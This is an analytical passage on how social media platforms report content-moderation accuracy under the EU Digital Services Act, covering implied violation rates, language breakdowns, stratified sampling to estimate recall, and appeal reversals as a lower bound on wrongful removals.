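Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports of eight large social media platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms' overall figures also contain a clue to the posts behind them. If a share π of the posts break the rules, the classifier misses π(1 − R) of all posts and wrongly flags πR(1 − P)/P of them, where R is recall and P is precision. These are all its errors, so

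1 − accuracy = π × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

Solving for π gives the last column of the table. The other columns are the platforms' own figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most 1% |
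| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | none fits |

YouTube's three figures for user content are consistent with one another. Out of a million items, about 10,814 would break the rules. The classifier would catch 16 of them, miss the other 10,798 and wrongly flag about three harmless items. That makes 10,801 errors, or an accuracy of 98.92%. A program that flagged nothing would have the same accuracy to two decimal places, so accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when harm is rare.

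Facebook's figures are also consistent with one another. The company seems to round to two decimals, so an accuracy of 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 upwards. If 5,000 of a million posts broke the rules, Facebook would catch 2,600 and miss 2,400 at a recall of 0.52. At a precision of 0.96, it would also remove about 108 harmless posts. The accuracy would be 0.9975, which rounds to 1.00.

It is still doubtful that YouTube's systems miss 99.85% of violating content. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against breaches of its terms in those six months. If only a tenth of these were automatic, a recall of 0.0015 would imply about 1.7 billion violating items among 160 billion in total. That total is over 300 items for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly users in the EU, most of whom presumably post little. YouTube may have counted views instead of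 items, or treated content that people removed after an automatic flag as missed. Trujillo and colleagues also question how to interpret the figure, given that YouTube's recall for ads is almost perfect.

TikTok, X and Pinterest probably report high recall because of which posts they measured. Their figures imply that between 74% and 96% of those posts broke the rules, which can't be true of everything on their sites, so they may have used posts that software or users had already flagged. Recall on such a sample leaves out violating posts that nobody noticed, so TikTok's 0.938 doesn't show that it catches a larger share of violating posts than Facebook, which reports 0.52. Facebook's figure may be closer to what a reader would expect recall to mean.

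This calculation assumes that each platform took its three figures from one set of posts. Snapchat can't have done so, because its reported accuracy is too low. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy would be at least about 0.90, even if the sample contained no harmless posts that the classifier had correctly left alone. Snapchat may have averaged its figures over countries or defined accuracy differently. The combination could also be a mistake in the first version of its report, since the company released a second version on April 1, 2026, according to Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026).

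Precision also depends on which posts it covers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of all removals worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The EU reports for the second half of that year give 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. Both sets of figures may be right, since the EU template covers only automatic removals. Someone who saw only the EU figure for Instagram might conclude that 3% of its removals were mistakes, when the worldwide share could have been four times as high.

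### Languages, countries and missing breakdowns

Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Trujillo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether LinkedIn reported by language or by country. In their analysis, they list it among the platforms that reported by language and count 22 languages, but in their later assessment of the platform they say it reported by country. The first is more likely, because they say elsewhere that three platforms reported by country, and those are Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

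A figure for a whole country can hide gaps between languages like those found in tests of guard models. If 90% of a country's violating posts are in its main language, where recall is 90%, and the rest are in a minority language, where recall is 30%, the country's overall recall is 84%. Most violating posts in the minority language would stay up, and the report would not show it. Even a complete breakdown by official language leaves out Arabic and Russian, which many people in the EU use online.

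Some platforms may currently be unable to break their figures down by language. Snapchat said that it doesn't generally track the language of posts and can't do so for some types of content. According to a passage quoted in Checkstep's *User Languages and the Digital Services Act*, the reporting instructions also exclude violations from the language figures if they lie only in an image. Trujillo and colleagues think that Pinterest left out the language breakdown because its content is mostly visual.

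Outsiders can't fill the gap with the other data the act makes public. Platforms must send the Commission's Transparency Database a record of each moderation decision, and the eight platforms sent 630 million for the second half of 2025. But *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of the database, notes that platforms don't have to record the post's language.

### Estimating recall when most posts are harmless

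Before the Commission adopted its template, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) proposed reading "accuracy" as precision and recall in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. Their legal argument starts from the EU's AI Act, which also requires "accuracy" without defining it. The expert guidelines behind that act note that plain accuracy may not be the best measure for every application. Wei and colleagues then connect precision and recall to rights that the Digital Services Act has to balance. Low precision means that a platform removes a lot of lawful speech, which interferes with freedom of expression. Low recall means that it leaves up illegal content such as hate speech, which interferes with the right to non-discrimination.

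A filter built from ten keywords to show that accuracy alone can be misleading was about 95% accurate on 1.7 million texts from Civil Comments, but its precision was 58% and it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

The template now includes both precision and recall, but recall is much harder to estimate. People can estimate precision by labeling a random sample of removed posts. For recall, they also need to estimate how many violating posts are still up, and these are scattered among a huge number of harmless ones.

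Posts that break the rules are rare, so measuring their share of visible posts takes a large sample, as with Anthropic's refusal rate. To estimate that share to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 9,500 random posts if the share is 1%. If it is 0.1%, they would have to label about 96,000 per language, or 2.3 million for all 24 languages. The act also has to respect companies' freedom to conduct a business, and Wei and colleagues argue that a needlessly expensive reporting duty would interfere with that freedom.

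Their solution is stratified sampling. A classifier scores all the visible posts and sorts them into bins by score. People then label a random sample from each bin, and each bin's result is weighted by the number of posts in it. In this invented example, a million posts remain visible after moderation.

| Classifier score | Posts | Labelled | Violating posts found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
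| Low | 900,000 | 1,800 | 1 | 500 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,200 | 24 | 1,800 |
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 4,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 225 | 6,300 |

If the platform had correctly removed 5,000 posts, its recall would be 5,000/(5,000 + 6,300), or 44%. A simple random sample would need about 14,500 labels to estimate equally precisely how many violating posts are still up.

The classifier only affects which items people review, and people supply every label. A bad classifier therefore makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result. This is useful for languages that a platform's classifiers handle poorly, where an error rate based on the classifier's output would be least trustworthy.

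The low-scoring bin remains a weak point. The single violating post found there represents 500 others. If the sample had contained none, the estimated recall would be 46%, and with two it would be 42%. The bin also needs more labels than the other two combined, although almost everything in it is harmless.

Savings were smaller in the researchers' own tests than in this example. On Civil Comments, the best version saved up to half of the labels. On six Reddit forums, it saved between 15% and 42%, with a classifier trained on data from a different forum to spot personal attacks.

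The Reddit test also shows how much recall can vary within one platform. Wei and colleagues estimated that 7% of the visible comments in r/politics were personal attacks, compared with 1.5% in r/legaladvice. They couldn't see most of the removed comments, so they counted every removal as a correctly removed attack. Their recall figures, 10% in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice, are therefore upper limits. The r/legaladvice figure may be far too high, because moderators there remove many comments for being off topic. Human moderators also made some of the removals in the test, and the act's accuracy figures don't cover their decisions.

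Sampling doesn't determine which posts should count. Wei and colleagues discuss counting either all visible content or only content that users have reported as illegal. Recall on reported content takes less work to measure, and platforms have a legal duty to examine those reports, but it would omit whatever users don't report. A regulator could ask for both figures, as long as platforms published them separately.

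### What successful appeals can prove

Through user appeals, platforms already have a large set of removals that were reviewed a second time. Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the act's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The error rate for all removals may differ from 30%, because users who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts were removed, and many with a good case never appeal.

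Davy describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had evidently made more mistakes, but nobody outside the company could tell from these counts what share of the 66.6 million actions were mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues propose using successful appeals as a lower limit on mistakes, rather than an estimate of them. Suppose a platform automatically removes D posts, F of them wrongly, and reverses R of these removals on appeal. If each reversal corrects a real mistake, then R ≤ F, so the share of removals that were wrong, F/D, is at least R/D. This limit holds regardless of who appeals, but if few people do, R is small and the limit is weak.

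In one example, a platform removes one million posts and sets itself an error budget of 3%, which means a precision of at least 97%.

1. The budget allows 30,000 wrongful removals.
2. The platform reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, so at least 4.7% were wrong.
3. Precision was therefore at most 95.3%, and the platform missed its target.

Some reversals may not correct real mistakes. If a share ε of them don't, the lower limit falls to (1 − ε) × 4.7%. The platform would still have missed its target unless ε were at least

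1 − 30,000/47,000 = 36.2%

The platform would have to argue that it was wrong to grant more than a third of the successful appeals. The check also works before all appeals are decided, because once the platform has reversed more than 30,000 removals, about 64% of the eventual total, it has missed the target regardless of how later appeals turn out.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- Every reversal must belong to one of the million removals, and none may count twice. Comparing the reversals from one half-year with the removals from the same half-year would break this rule, because some of the reversals would concern older removals.
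- The second reviewer must have judged the same evidence, under the same rules and by the same standard. A post restored out of goodwill, or because the user supplied new context, doesn't show that the original removal was wrong.
- The target must apply to this particular set of removals, and the platform must have fixed it before it knew the results.

The first condition is the most likely to fail. If a platform seems to have missed its target, Agarwal and colleagues advise checking for mismatched records before blaming its moderation.

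A platform also can't prove this way that its moderation is good. If it had reversed only 10,000 removals, the true number of mistakes could be 10,000 or 200,000. It could also improve its apparent record by rejecting more appeals, and there is some evidence that platforms reject valid ones. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies received more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, although users who take a dispute that far are not typical.

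User reports give a similar upper limit on recall. If the platform removes 140,000 violating posts only after users report them, recall can't be higher than 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, even if all of the million automatic removals were correct. This limit doesn't hold if other systems removed violating posts that aren't counted in the million.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its authors did not test the check on records from Meta or any other platform. They raise the main legal objection themselves, which is that the act requires platforms to report the error rate they had but not to set a target in advance, so there is no target for the 4.7% to exceed. They suggest requiring a target for each defined set of removals, but admit that platforms would then have a reason to choose one they could easily meet. The check is also circular if a platform calculates its accuracy from appeals,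 as X once did.

A regulator could still compare a platform's published precision with its reversals. A platform that reported 96% precision but had reversed 4.7% of the same removals would need to explain the discrepancy. Agarwal and colleagues show that such a contradiction is evidence of a faulty audit or mismatched records, not of poor moderation. If a sound audit finds more mistakes, the published precision falls, and more reversals are needed to contradict it. But the comparison is still useful for checking whether a published error rate is true, because that requires finding faulty audits.

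The comparison requires a reliable count of removals, and some platforms have published two very different counts. YouTube's report for the second half of 2025 lists about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, while the Commission's database lists 170,000. LinkedIn's figures are 4 million and 150,000. Facebook's counts are much closer, at 172 million and 184 million, but its report describes extensive automated moderation, while its records in the database mark no decisions as fully automated.
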